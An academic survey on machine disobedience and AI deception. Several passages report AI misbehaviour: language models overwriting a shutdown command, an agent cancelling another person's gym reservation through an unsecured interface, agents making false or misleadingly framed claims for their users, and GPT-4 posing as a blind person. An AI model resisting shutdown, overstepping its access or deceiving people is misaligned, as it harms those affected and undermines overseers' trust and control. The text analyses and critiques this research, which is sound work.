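In *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022) warn against confusing true disobedience with behaviour that merely fails to conform to a command. They distinguish common figurative talk of disobedience, as when a driver says that the car is refusing to start, from talk that implies agency in a deeper sense. On their account, an act of true disobedience requires some understanding of the command it violates.

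Suppose a warehouse worker tells two delivery robots to turn left. The first registers the command as "right" and turns right. The second registers it correctly but detects a ladder across the left-hand aisle and also turns right. Only the second robot departed from a command it had registered correctly. The worker can check this by moving the ladder and repeating the command. If the robot now turns left, the ladder explains its earlier turn. If it turns right again, its steering may be faulty. This check can show that the robot's behaviour depends on what the command says, but not that the robot understands words as people do. The phrase "some understanding" also leaves room to disagree about how much is enough.

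Aha and Coman (2017) used a much wider category in *The AI Rebellion*. They defined "rebel agents" as AI agents that can object to or reject goals or plans that others give them, or challenge the attitudes or behaviour of those others. "Rebellion" was their umbrella term for reluctance, protest, refusal and similar attitudes. One existing example they gave is a hand-held tool that physically resists a movement that would violate the task specification.

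Aha and Coman wanted to dissociate machine disobedience from robot uprisings. They imagined an engineer called Cara who refuses to continue with a project until her supervisor delays the release, because a flaw could endanger users. Cara's refusal makes her the heroine, and they saw no reason why a similar refusal would be less useful from a machine.

However, a machine needs few capabilities to fit their category. One possible trigger they mention is a line of code that starts a rebellion once a variable called "discontent" rises above 5. A program could contain that line without registering what anyone had told it to do, and McDermott's complaint about wishful names would apply to the variable. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, point out that the category also includes robots that disobey unintentionally because they misunderstood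 a command.

The robot that registered "right" is therefore a rebel in this wide sense, but it isn't disobedient in Arnold and colleagues' sense. The wide category is useful to designers who want to anticipate every way a robot might depart from a command. But calling the same robot a rebel in an incident report would suggest an understanding that nobody had shown it to have.

### A guide robot at the kerb

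*The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) describes what a robot would have to work out to disobey well. Its model is the guide dog, which learns to refuse a command that would endanger its handler. Mirsky and Stone call this intelligent disobedience.

Suppose a blind man is walking with a guide robot to a pharmacy across the road. The robot stops at the kerb, and he says "hop up", the usual command for urging on a guide dog that has stalled. He hasn't noticed an approaching car. Mirsky and Stone divide the robot's task into five steps:

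1. Global objectives. The robot needs standing aims that hold on every trip, such as keeping its handler safe, and it has to understand its surroundings and its own abilities well enough to pursue them.
2. Local objectives. It works out what the handler wants now, which is to reach the pharmacy.
3. Plan recognition. It works out how he expects to get there. There may be several crossings nearby, and the robot has to infer that he means to use this one.
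4. Consistency check. It compares his plan with its objectives and finds that stepping off the kerb now would put him in danger.
5. Mediation. It decides what to do about the conflict. It can wait for the car to pass, lead him to another crossing or, in an extreme case, set his aim aside altogether.

A robot that reasons about where its handler is trying to go can do more than stop. Mirsky and Stone don't count built-in safety limits as intelligent disobedience, because a smart wheelchair that won't let its user hit a wall does not reason about the user's goal. A conflict can also end without disobedience, for example if the robot asks the handler what he meant and he changes his plan.

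Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, contrasts machines that can disobey with a factory robot arm that repeats a fixed sequence of motions and senses nothing. If the part it should pick up is missing, the arm goes through the same motions anyway. If a motor fault stops the arm, a worker who presses the start button may feel that it is refusing, but Mirsky calls this only "perceived disobedience". The arm has no objective to protect, does not infer the worker's plan and detects no conflict.

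A guide robot waiting for a car to pass and a robot arm with a broken motor both stay still after a command to move, so an observer can't tell the two cases apart by their stillness alone. They differ when the circumstances change. The guide robot will cross once the car has passed, but the arm won't move until someone repairs the motor.

In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) use an agent's reasons to distinguish disobedience from other violations. They define disobedience as the intentional violation of a norm, and propose a procedure for institutions that supervise agents. The institution first establishes which rule applied and whether the agent broke it, then checks any argument the agent offers against evidence such as logs, sensor data and witness reports. If the agent has a valid excuse, such as not knowing the rule, the violation was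 unintentional. If it has a valid justification, such as a robot guide dog having detected a car running a red light, the institution records the violation but waives the penalty. A driverless taxi that speeds on an empty road only to arrive sooner has no justification and incurs the penalty.

Under this procedure, a violation that fits no other category counts as direct disobedience, meaning that the agent broke the rule on purpose. Slavkovik and colleagues assume that agents can give reasons for what they do, and this default is risky where that assumption fails. If a hidden fault made a machine break a rule and the machine offered no excuse, the institution would record an intentional violation. A language model, by contrast, can produce a plausible reason for almost anything, including a fault. The check against evidence offers some protection, but an invented reason could pass because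 the minimum requirement is only that the argument is relevant, fits the recorded account and does not conflict with reliable evidence.

### Whose instruction the machine broke

Mirsky argues that a guide robot disobeys its user when it refuses the handler's command because a car is coming, even though its developers programmed it to do so. A sceptic may object that the robot is only doing what it was made to do. That shows that it obeys its developers, but on Mirsky's account it still disobeys its user, however the developers produced its ability to refuse.

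Disobedience is a relation between an agent and whoever gave the instruction, so the same act can disobey one person and obey another. A nurse who refuses a doctor's order because the hospital's rules forbid it disobeys the doctor and obeys the hospital. The refusal is still real if the hospital trained the nurse to make it, just as a guide dog's refusal of a command is real even though the dog was trained to refuse.

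But Mirsky also writes that the refusal is genuine disobedience from the user's perspective. That perspective cannot be enough on its own, because from the factory worker's perspective, the broken arm refused too. The reply shows that programming does not rule out disobedience, but calling a refusal disobedience still requires evidence that the machine registered the command and that its refusal depended on what the command would lead to.

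Another of Mirsky's examples stretches the meaning of disobedience further. After ChatGPT became excessively agreeable, OpenAI added tests for this to its quality checks. Mirsky treats a less agreeable ChatGPT as one that overrides its users' implicit commands to agree with them. But a preference for agreement is not quite an instruction, and OpenAI decided how agreeable ChatGPT should be. Saying that ChatGPT disobeys its users here describes OpenAI's decision as an act of ChatGPT.

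A report that a machine disobeyed is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose instruction the machine broke. The guide robot broke its handler's command but followed its developers' design. The shop's chatbot from the earlier example disobeys the customer if it keeps the discount code secret, and the shop if it gives the code away. A reader told only that the chatbot disobeyed can't tell which happened, and so can't tell whether the shop has anything to explain.

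The instruction may also come from the deployer rather than the user. Mirsky imagines a warehouse robot that leaves its fenced area during a fire to carry explosive materials away. The company that runs the warehouse had restricted the robot to that area. If the developer had programmed an exception for fires, the robot would break the deployer's rule while following the developer's design, and the two companies might well disagree about whether it had malfunctioned.

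Sometimes the same people give a model conflicting instructions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut themselves down. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even after being explicitly told not to. A model that does this breaks the instruction to shut down but follows the instruction to solve the problems. The headline "AI resists shutdown" mentions only the first instruction. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task.

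An agent can also do something its user never wanted without breaking any of the user's instructions. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent did so by cancelling another member's reservation through an unsecured interface to the booking system. The agent did something he never asked for, but it did not disobey him, because he had not forbidden it. Describing the incident this way also raises the questions of who should have set a limit and why the gym's system let a stranger cancel the reservation.

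If a machine's refusal follows its developers' design, as the sceptic objects, the developers can be asked to explain it. The sceptic may not intend this implication, but Mirsky and Stone accept it, writing that once a robot can override its handler's decisions, its designers become accountable for the consequences.

### One missing file and three definitions of deception

An agent that departs from its instructions may also give a misleading account of what it did. In *AI Rebel Agents*, Coman and Aha (2018) call the ability to produce stories that justify a rebellion "counternarrative intelligence", which they say an agent may use "either sincerely or deceptively". Distinguishing the two requires a definition of deception.

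Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to combine twelve monthly sales files into a yearly report. The file for March is missing. The agent adds up the other eleven and writes, "The yearly report is finished." This message leads the bookkeeper to believe, falsely, that the total covers the whole year, and she sends it to a tax adviser.

Several explanations are possible. The script that adds up the files may skip missing ones without reporting an error, so nothing about March reached the language model that wrote the message. Perhaps an error message did reach the model, but the company had told it to keep every report to one short sentence. Or perhaps the error message reached the model, but its training had rewarded reports that users accept, and users rarely accept reports that mention missing data.

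Philosophers traditionally define deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to believe something that one knows or believes to be false. This definition excludes honest mistakes, such as giving someone the wrong departure time from an old timetable. Summerfield and colleagues similarly require a deceiver to mislead another agent while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. For example, a model might send a bookkeeper a report without mentioning that an error left a gap in it. If the model never received information about the error, it had no accurate representation of the facts, and its message was a mistake. If it left out the gap only to be brief, it misled her as a side effect. If it left out the gap so that she would accept the report, it deceived her, provided that its internal states amount to knowing and intending.

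Peter Park and colleagues avoid that condition in their survey *AI Deception* (2024). They define deception by its function, as the systematic inducement of false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth. This leaves open whether the system believes or intends anything. Taraz and colleagues adopt a similar definition, in which "systematically" means in a goal-directed way rather than at random. Under their definition, an agent can also deceive with true statements, through framing or omission. A single message about a missing file can't establish deception of this kind. That would require evidence that the agent regularly fails to mention such gaps and that doing so serves some result.

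Functional definitions can still classify the same agent differently. Gupta and colleagues suggest two definitions of deception that researchers could measure. The first is systematically producing outputs that make an evaluator less accurate about the facts. The second is producing false statements that increase the model's reward while the model has access to the correct information. An agent whose script always skips missing files, without passing the model any information about them, deceives people under the first definition but not the second. Gupta and colleagues do not choose between the two, and ask only that researchers state what they count as deception in each study.

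In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues kept belief and intention in their definition of deception, but defined both so that researchers can test for them in a machine. An agent deceives someone about a claim if it intentionally causes that person's decision, the person believes the claim although it is false, and the agent does not believe it. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would if it had observed that the claim was true, and would act differently if it had observed that the claim was false.

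Under their test, an agent intended a result if it would have had no reason to act as it did had that result been guaranteed. Suppose the agent earns 10 points when the bookkeeper accepts a report and 0 when she sends it back. She accepts "finished" but sends back "finished, but March is missing." If her acceptance were guaranteed, both messages would earn 10 points, and the agent would have no reason to omit that March is missing. By this test, it intended to get her to accept the report.

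Suppose instead that the agent earns 10 points for a short message and 9 for a longer, candid one, whatever the bookkeeper does. It would still send the short message if her acceptance were guaranteed, because that message earns more. Her acceptance is therefore a side effect, and the agent does not deceive her in Ward and colleagues' sense.

The belief condition is hard to check here. If an agent writes "finished" whether or not a file is missing, the message doesn't show whether the agent believes the file is missing. An investigator would need to find something else that the agent does differently when a file is missing, such as searching other folders for it. The points are also an idealisation, since nobody can look up a score that a language model is pursuing at a given moment.

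| Why the message left out March | Traditional definition | Functional definition | Ward and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error ever reached the model | Not deception | Depends on the measure | Not deception |
| The model keeps every report short | Not deception | Unclear, since the false belief serves no purpose | Not deception |
| Users accept reports that admit no gap | Deception, if the model can know and intend | Deception, if it happens regularly | Deception, if other behaviour shows that the model registered the gap |

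The bookkeeper receives the same five words in every case. To find out which explanation is right, she needs the logs, the company's instructions to the agent and some knowledge of how the developer trained it. She may not have access to any of these.

### When the label serves as evidence

Researchers have reported many cases of deception by language models. Critics reply that some of these researchers give a behaviour a name from everyday psychology and then treat the name as proof of the mental state. Freire and colleagues make the same point about experts in general, who can use words that assume the understanding or agency in dispute.

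AI "scheming" is the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him. Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in scheming studies, which they say rely on striking anecdotes, lack control conditions and use mental language that the findings do not support.

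Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study that closely resembles the case of the missing file. Researchers told a model it was an assistant at an electric vehicle company and asked it to write positive comments about the company's research. They then told it the company was being audited and asked it to report any unethical requests it had received. The model did not mention the comments, and the researchers called this spontaneous deception. Summerfield and colleagues object that the researchers confused omitting something with doing something, and that the model may not have regarded the request as unethical.

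The objection about omission is not very strong, because people can deceive by leaving things out. A seller who lists a car's recent repairs but doesn't mention its cracked engine may deceive the buyer without saying anything false. The more serious objection is that the model had nothing to conceal if it did not treat the request as unethical. The study would need to rule this out to show that the omission was deception in the traditional sense.

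A label can also hide the people involved. In a well-known story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and posed as a blind person to explain why it needed help. According to Summerfield and colleagues, a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't. "GPT-4 deceived a worker" may be a fair description of the message, but it leaves out the researcher who made the exchange possible.

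Gupta and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, ask researchers to match their wording to the kind of evidence they have, which may be behavioural, functional or causal. Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate under stated conditions. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has a further effect, such as misleading people. Causal evidence shows why the model does it, and comes from experiments that change a suspected cause and rule out other explanations. Without causal evidence, they would treat any claim about a model's intentions as unsupported.

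They also tested two deception detectors that classify a model's internal activity as honest or deceptive. The detectors often gave a "deceptive" label to material in which nobody was trying to mislead anyone, such as sarcasm, replies to a request for "wrong answers only", the mistaken beliefs of a medieval peasant, and deceptive lines that the model was only translating or rehearsing as an actor. The detectors seem to respond partly to features that often accompany deception, such as false statements, rather than to an attempt to deceive.

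The data can be unreliable as well. Gupta and colleagues examined a published set of deception tests whose makers reported 97.1 percent agreement with human judges. They found that 18 percent of the scenarios lacked the information needed to establish the truth, so nobody can say whether the model's answers in those scenarios were false, let alone deceptive.

The evidence needed in the bookkeeper's case therefore depends on the definition. For a functional definition, researchers could give the agent many tasks with and without missing files, vary the wording and check what readers of its reports come to believe. Ward and colleagues' definition also calls for experiments that vary whether the agent observes the gap and whether anything depends on the user's acceptance. The traditional definition requires a further reason to think that the model's internal states work as beliefs and intentions.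 Researchers might look for an internal record of the missing file and alter it to see whether the report changes, as in the Othello experiment, though that would not settle whether the record is a belief.

Both groups of critics allow some use of these words. Summerfield and colleagues accept that a reasonable description of a model can include terms for human mental states, and Gupta and colleagues call "does this model deceive?" a reasonable place to start. The strongest worry about their standards is that they could delay regulation. Demands for more evidence have done so for tobacco and fossil fuels, and a deceptive AI system could do great harm before anyone had shown what caused its behaviour. Gupta and colleagues answer that behavioural evidence is already enough to justify monitoring, further investigation and incident reports. A regulator can act on an agent's high rate of misleading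 reports without first showing that the agent meant to mislead.

### What a forecast leaves open

Taraz and colleagues defend intentional vocabulary by arguing that it predicts behaviour. In their November 2026 study, personal agents divide up work for the employees of a simulated company. Alice and Carol have each told colleagues in private that they refuse to work with Bob, who has harassed them. One of them has to work with him, and the agents may not reveal anything their employees shared in private. Another agent keeps asking for reasons. An agent therefore can't at the same time be honest, keep the secret and get the assignment its employee wants.

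Nobody told the agents to deceive. Of 140 agents running on seven open-weight models, whose written reasoning the researchers could read, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of these, 41 made false claims, for example about how well prepared the employee was for the other task. Another 66 made no false claim but gave a true consideration as if it were the real reason. Most of the remaining 28 declined to explain.

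Taraz and colleagues answer this criticism by arguing that an observer who attributes a goal to an agent after watching the first half of a run can predict the second half far better than one who does not. They say this usually held in their experiments, but they give no figure for the improvement. They do not claim that the agents have the mental states these words would describe in a person.

One of their experiments supports attributing a goal to an agent, using the kind of comparison that critics ask for. Alice's colleague George asks her for help at four o'clock, and Bob then proposes a meeting at the same time. When Alice wanted to avoid Bob, her agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, presented George's request as a fixed commitment in eight of ten runs. When she had no such wish, it usually suggested moving George's meeting. This difference can be explained by saying that the agent was trying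 to keep Alice away from Bob, but not by saying that it thought the appointment was fixed. Agents on one other model used the excuse in at least six of ten runs, but agents on three others did so in two at most, so an observer would have to check for each model whether attributing the goal predicts what the agent does.

A good forecast supports the claim that an agent has a goal, but deception in the traditional sense also depends on what the agent believes when it speaks. Taraz and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' written reasoning fluctuates so much that it is often hard to tell whether an agent holds a specific belief at a given moment or acted intentionally. They therefore leave intention out of their definition of deception.

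Their results show that such a belief can be unstable. Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 had acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. But 18 of them then argued the doubt away, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. Carol's agent, for instance, first noted that calling her strong for the task would contradict the evidence, and later concluded that this was "not a lie". The agent deceived Carol's colleagues under the functional definition, because it misled them in pursuit of the assignment. It is unclear whether it deceived them under the traditional definition, since it may have believed the claim by the time it sent the message.

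The choice of definition can change whether a remedy seems to work. Taraz and colleagues told five of the models never to lie on the employee's behalf. The number of agents making false claims stayed at about 30 in 100, but the number that did so without acknowledging it in their reasoning rose from 9 to 16. The effect is small and comes from a single scenario. Still, a monitor that counted only acknowledged falsehoods would have recorded less deception, although about as many agents made false claims as before.

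## How talk of goals and refusals helps people and machines coordinate

Describing a machine in terms of goals and beliefs can help someone work with it, even if the description leaves open what the machine really believes. Suppose a trainer gives a guide robot to a blind man and tells him, "It wants to keep you safe, so it won't cross if it thinks a car is coming." He learns nothing about its cameras or software, but he can now predict that it will sometimes stay at the kerb when told to cross. He can leave a few minutes early, and wait when the robot stops instead of pulling at its handle. If the robot announces "Car from the left", he can withdraw the command or, if he knows the car is parked, tell the robot so.

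Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, imagined a car factory where a welding robot called Calvin takes requests from two employees, Alfred and Brenda. When Brenda asks it to paint a car, Calvin refuses because it doesn't know how to paint. When she asks it to weld four more cars that day, it refuses because it has already promised to weld Alfred's. These reasons let Brenda respond differently to each refusal, which a bare "no" would not. She has to find someone else to do the painting, but Alfred could release Calvin from its promise. He declines, so she turns to Dashiel, the program that coordinates the plant, and Dashiel orders Calvin to weld two of her cars before it returns to Alfred's.

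Brenda can use the reason Calvin gives to find the people who can change the schedule. She can't learn from it who set Dashiel's priorities or who let a program settle a dispute between two employees, and Shoham leaves this out of the story too.

### What "intention" means in the code

In Shoham's agent-oriented programming, a program's state consists of components such as beliefs, capabilities and commitments, and programs send one another messages that inform, request, promise or decline. An agent commits itself only to what it believes it can do. By default, it keeps a commitment until the other party releases it or it finds that it can no longer do what it promised. It may change its own decisions freely but can't cancel a commitment to someone else, so others can rely on its promises.

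Shoham knew of McDermott's complaint about wishful names and set three conditions for using a mental word. The word must have a precise theory that roughly matches its everyday use, the component it describes must obey that theory, and the theory must be of real use in designing or analysing the machine. Saying that a light switch passes current whenever it believes we want it to fails the last condition, because we already understand switches well enough without this description. Computer scientists who studied networks met all three conditions with the word "know". They defined a processor as knowing a fact if the fact holds in every state of the network compatible with the processor's own state, and used this definition to prove that communication protocols work.

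The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model gives "intention" a similarly exact meaning. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, explain it with a system that manages aircraft arriving at an airport. Its beliefs are stored information about the likely state of the world, such as the wind. Its desires are its objectives, which can conflict, since it may be impossible to land every aircraft on time while making the fullest use of the runway. Its intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen.

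Rao and Georgeff's program needs intentions because the world changes while it is calculating. If it reconsidered everything whenever the wind shifted, it might finish too late, but if it never reconsidered, it could carry out a plan that no longer worked. The program therefore repeats a cycle in which it reads new events, lists its options, adopts some of them as intentions, carries out the next action, and drops any intention it has fulfilled or can no longer fulfil.

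Programmers can choose how firmly an agent keeps to its plans. A "blindly committed" agent rejects any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments. A "single-minded" agent drops a plan when its beliefs change in a relevant way, and an "open-minded" agent also drops one when its desires change. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, had already analysed intention by specifying when an agent can drop its goals. They meant their analysis both as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action.

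In 1995 Sydney airport was testing a system of this kind, called OASIS, on live radar data. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft and a sequencing agent that decided the landing order. The sequencing agent was single-minded, meaning that it kept to its landing order until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or no longer believed that the next one could arrive at its assigned time. Someone who knew that the agent "intended" a certain order could therefore predict that a shift in the wind would not change it as long as the next aircraft could still arrive on time.

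Rao and Georgeff say that storing beliefs, desires and intentions separately is useful when a system has to communicate with people, and they expect this design to make software easier to build and maintain. They report that when developers of an air-combat simulation replaced FORTRAN rules for pilots' reasoning with plans based on these concepts, the time needed to change tactics fell from two months to less than a day. But the developers also gained a simpler programming language and plans they could add one at a time, so the mental vocabulary may explain only part of the speedup.

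An agent built on a language model may write "I intend to finish the report", but no rule in its code keeps it to that plan unless its developers have added one.

### A game between a handler and a guide

A guide robot must be able to refuse some commands as well as keep to a plan. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) worked out mathematically how a machine that can refuse commands and the person giving them should each behave. The handler, or leader, proposes an action, and the guide, or follower, then obeys or disobeys. If the guide obeys, the action goes ahead. If it disobeys, both stay where they are and the handler proposes again. The game ends when the handler reaches a goal or comes to harm.

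A handler gives commands to a follower, which can refuse them. Every possible action reaches the goal, harms the handler or does neither. The follower can tell which of these an action will do, but the handler recognises only the actions that reach the goal and can't tell harmful actions from those that do neither. The handler scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm, while the follower scores 1 for refusing a harmful command and −1 for refusing a harmless one.

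Hornig and Mirsky conclude that if the handler can reach the goal from the starting point, the handler and follower will get there in a finite number of steps when both act optimally. The follower's best strategy is to refuse harmful commands and obey all others, so the handler can propose actions without being able to see their risks. The follower also needs no reward for reaching the goal, so a designer could in principle build a robot that attends only to safety. In Mirsky and Stone's five-step model, by contrast, the robot also has to work out where its handler wants to go.

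The handler may also end up in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of positions from which safe actions never lead to the goal. For example, the handler might be on a traffic island where every step into the road is dangerous and the only safe moves are along the island. The robot could keep refusing dangerous commands and score a point each time, but the handler would never reach the pharmacy. The handler can avoid such a trap by insisting on an action that reaches the goal, if one is still available.

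The game is much simpler than a real crossing. Its dangers never change, so a car that makes crossing dangerous never drives away. An action that reaches the goal is never harmful in the game, but crossing a real road may take the man to the pharmacy or put him in front of a car. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real surroundings change and that a real follower could make mistakes. The follower also cannot explain a refusal, and they leave the question of how people would respond to a refusal to future studies.

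### A hundred commands to cross

A robot that makes mistakes can still be useful to a handler who expects it to refuse. Suppose the blind man gives 100 commands to cross, and five of those times a car is coming that he hasn't noticed. The robot rightly refuses four of those five commands and wrongly refuses two of the other 95.

| | Unnoticed car | No car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot refuses** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
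| **Robot obeys** | 1 | 93 | 94 |
| **Total** | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Before the robot responds, the chance of an unnoticed car is 5 percent. The chance rises to four in six, or about 67 percent, if the robot refuses, and falls to one in 94, or about 1 percent, if it obeys. Over 100 crossings, a man who took every refusal for a fault and walked on anyway would step out in front of all five cars. If he waited after each refusal, he would step out in front of one and wait needlessly twice.

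He would gladly accept that exchange, but the game's scoring doesn't reflect this. In Hornig and Mirsky's version for training software, the follower also loses a point for obeying a harmful command. The robot would score 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, because each needless stop loses as many points as leading the man in front of a car. A designer who used these scores unchanged could produce a robot that refuses too rarely.

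A stop is less useful when the robot doesn't explain it. Suppose the robot also stalls on 12 of the 93 safe crossings because a wheel jams. It now stops 18 times, and a car is coming in only four of those cases, or 22 percent. The man has good reason to suspect a fault each time, and after a few jammed wheels he may start to cross anyway. If the robot says "car" or "wheel" when it stops, a car is again coming in 67 percent of the cases where it says "car", and when it says "wheel" he can free the wheel without waiting for traffic. An explanation can also help with the two mistaken refusals. If the robot says "car from the left", for example, he may hear that the car there is parked with its engine running. All this depends on the stated reason being the real one, and a fluent sentence doesn't guarantee that.

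*How Can We Make Robots Intelligible?* reports that people saw a robot's behaviour as caused by what it perceived if the sign of perception came no more than 600 milliseconds before the action. It also recommends that perception and behaviour match more than 90 percent of the time so that people keep trusting the robot. Before the wheel trouble, the guide robot responds correctly to the traffic in 97 of 100 cases, but in only four of its six refusals. A handler who remembers mainly the refusals may trust it less than its overall record deserves.

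### Rules that an agent can break

A handler and a robot can agree on what a refusal means, but strangers who share a road need rules. Slavkovik and colleagues, who define disobedience as intentional norm violation, call norms "a necessary coordination tool". A speed limit, for example, helps pedestrians and drivers predict how fast cars will go. Engineers could instead build in a constraint that prevents every driverless taxi from speeding, but then a taxi couldn't hurry a passenger to hospital in an emergency. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that nobody can write constraints in advance for every situation outside a small, controlled environment, so an agent sometimes has to be able to break a rule.

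If others are to go on relying on the rule, whoever enforces it has to work out why the agent broke it. Besides the direct disobedience and justified exceptions described earlier, Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish two more kinds of disobedience:

- Civil disobedience, as when activists openly post banned images of breasts to promote cancer screening and accept that the platform will ban them. The institution imposes the penalty but also records the protest as a sign that the rule may need changing.
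- Trolling, such as a driverless car that always speeds because its owner wants to show that fines don't matter to the rich. The institution imposes the penalty and ignores the act when it considers reforms, though it may review the penalty.

The classification makes the reason for a refusal useful to people besides the one who hears it. A guide robot's handler may learn from a single refusal that they should wait, and the city may learn from a hundred similar refusals at the same crossing that the traffic lights are badly timed. Slavkovik and colleagues did not test their procedure experimentally, and they assume the institution makes no errors.

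Their examples also show how easily a motive can be attributed to the wrong party. In the trolling case, the owner wants to show off, but the classification describes the car as the disobedient agent. In another example, a household robot ignores its owner's request for a third beer and goes to recharge, since the owner may be too drunk to notice. The penalty, a complaint to the robot's manufacturer and a claim for reimbursement, falls on a company rather than the robot. Calling both machines disobedient helps an institution sort the cases, but the institution still has to find out whose motive or design led to each one.

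### Whether people predict and cooperate better

In 2019 there was little evidence on whether ordinary people predict robots better by attributing beliefs and goals to them. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, found it well established that people take this intentional stance toward robots, but wrote that its usefulness "remains largely unassessed". Most studies had asked people what they thought of a robot's mind, and very few had measured whether they could predict its behavior.

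One proposed test comes from child psychology. A participant sees that a robot has registered where an object is, then sees someone move the object while the robot is away. To predict correctly where the robot will look, the participant has to attribute a false belief to it. A prediction based only on the object's real location would be wrong, so the test can distinguish it from a prediction based on the robot's belief.

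*Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?* (Thellman, Koenders and colleagues, 2024) reports an online study in which 155 people watched a humanoid robot track a ball under one of two cups while a person deliberately distracted it and moved the ball twice. Nineteen percent predicted that the robot would still find the ball. The researchers took this as a sign that these participants implicitly credited the robot with beliefs about the person's intentions. Crediting the robot with such beliefs affected how participants later played a game with a virtual version of it, but not how they rated its reasoning when asked. Seeing the robot find the ball changed participants' ratings but not their play. What people say about a robot's mind may therefore be a poor guide to how they will act with it. The change in how participants played was also not necessarily an improvement.

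There is more evidence on cooperation, though much of it compares machines with people. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* reviews economic game experiments in which participants cooperated less readily when they thought they were playing against a machine. This doesn't show that they would cooperate more with the same machine if someone described it as having goals. Thellman et al. (2017) summarise a closer comparison by Wiese and colleagues, who found that people were more inclined to engage in joint attention with a robot (attending to the same thing together) when they treated it as an intentional system.

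When people act together, as when two people carry a table, they feel that they share control. In *When performing actions with robots*, Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024) found that participants had this feeling with the humanoid robot iCub when the researchers presented it as an intentional agent, but not when they presented it as a mechanical artefact. Brain measurements suggested that participants in the first case predicted the results of the robot's actions about as accurately as those of their own.

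A later experiment complicates this result. In *Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues* (2026), Navare, Hobbelink and colleagues had a person control the robot so that it moved exactly as a human would. They told participants in one session that a person was controlling the robot, and in the other that it was following a program. They expected people to attribute less intentionality to the supposedly programmed robot, but found signs of shared control in both sessions. Human movement may therefore be enough to produce shared control, whatever people believe about the robot's intentions. An exploratory analysis suggested that people still disengaged from the joint action earlier with a robot than with a human partner.

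The two experiments are compatible if a description matters mostly when the robot's behaviour is hard to interpret. Consistent with this, *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent* (2025) reports that when an on-screen agent's gaze was ambiguous, people were more likely to read it as a message if they believed a human controlled the agent. A guide robot that stops without explanation is also ambiguous, so a handler's expectations might matter a good deal, but none of the three experiments tested refusals.

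Robots can also use descriptions of people's minds. Angelopoulos et al. (2025) found that a robot that took human desires and beliefs into account was more transparent to people and caused fewer misunderstandings.

### Too much trust and the wrong beliefs

People who see a machine as a partner may also rely on it more than they should. In a 2014 experiment, Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put people in a driving simulator with an ordinary car, a self-driving car, or the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a voice. People trusted the self-driving car more when it had these human-like features. Thellman and Ziemke cite the experiment as evidence that attributing mental states to a vehicle affects people's willingness to trust it, but note that it didn't assess whether people predicted the vehicle's behaviour any better.

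Trusting a machine more is a problem only if the trust exceeds what its reliability justifies, and human-like design doesn't always increase trust. *Exploring the Effect of Anthropomorphic Design on Trust in Industrial Robots* describes an experiment in which 65 people worked on a virtual assembly task with either a mechanical-looking robot or a human-like one. Trust rose in both groups but did not differ significantly between them. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

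The guide robot shows how too much trust could do harm. It misses one in five of the cars that its handler hasn't noticed. If he relies on it so much that he listens less carefully, and fails to notice ten cars in 100 crossings instead of five, the robot will miss about two of them instead of one. He is still safer than if he crossed alone and listened carefully, because he would then step out in front of five cars. If the robot missed half the cars, the same inattention would cancel the benefit.

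People may also feel less in control of their own actions when they work with a robot. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo et al. (2020) found that this sense of control fell about as much with a robot as with another person, but did not fall with an air pump that had the same influence on the task. They warn that this could have negative consequences where robots assist with care, such as in hospitals. The experiments measured how much control people felt, so they don't show that a nurse working with a robot would have less actual control or less responsibility.

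Predictions also fail when a machine perceives the world differently from a person. In the false-belief test, a person who has left the room can't see someone move an object, but a robot that has left may still receive images from a camera on the ceiling. Thellman and Ziemke argue in *The Perceptual Belief Problem* that most people who interact with robots may not understand how robots perceive things, and so can't reliably judge what a robot knows about their shared surroundings.

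Suppose a warehouse delivery robot has two painted eyes, but its only sensor is a laser scanner at ankle height. A worker who leans over its path with a box in her arms may think that it can see the box and will stop. She is right that the robot avoids obstacles it detects, but the scanner can't detect the box. The developer and the deployer know where the scanner is, and either could have told her, "It only sees things near the floor."

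## Whether an agent with goals can be responsible for what it does

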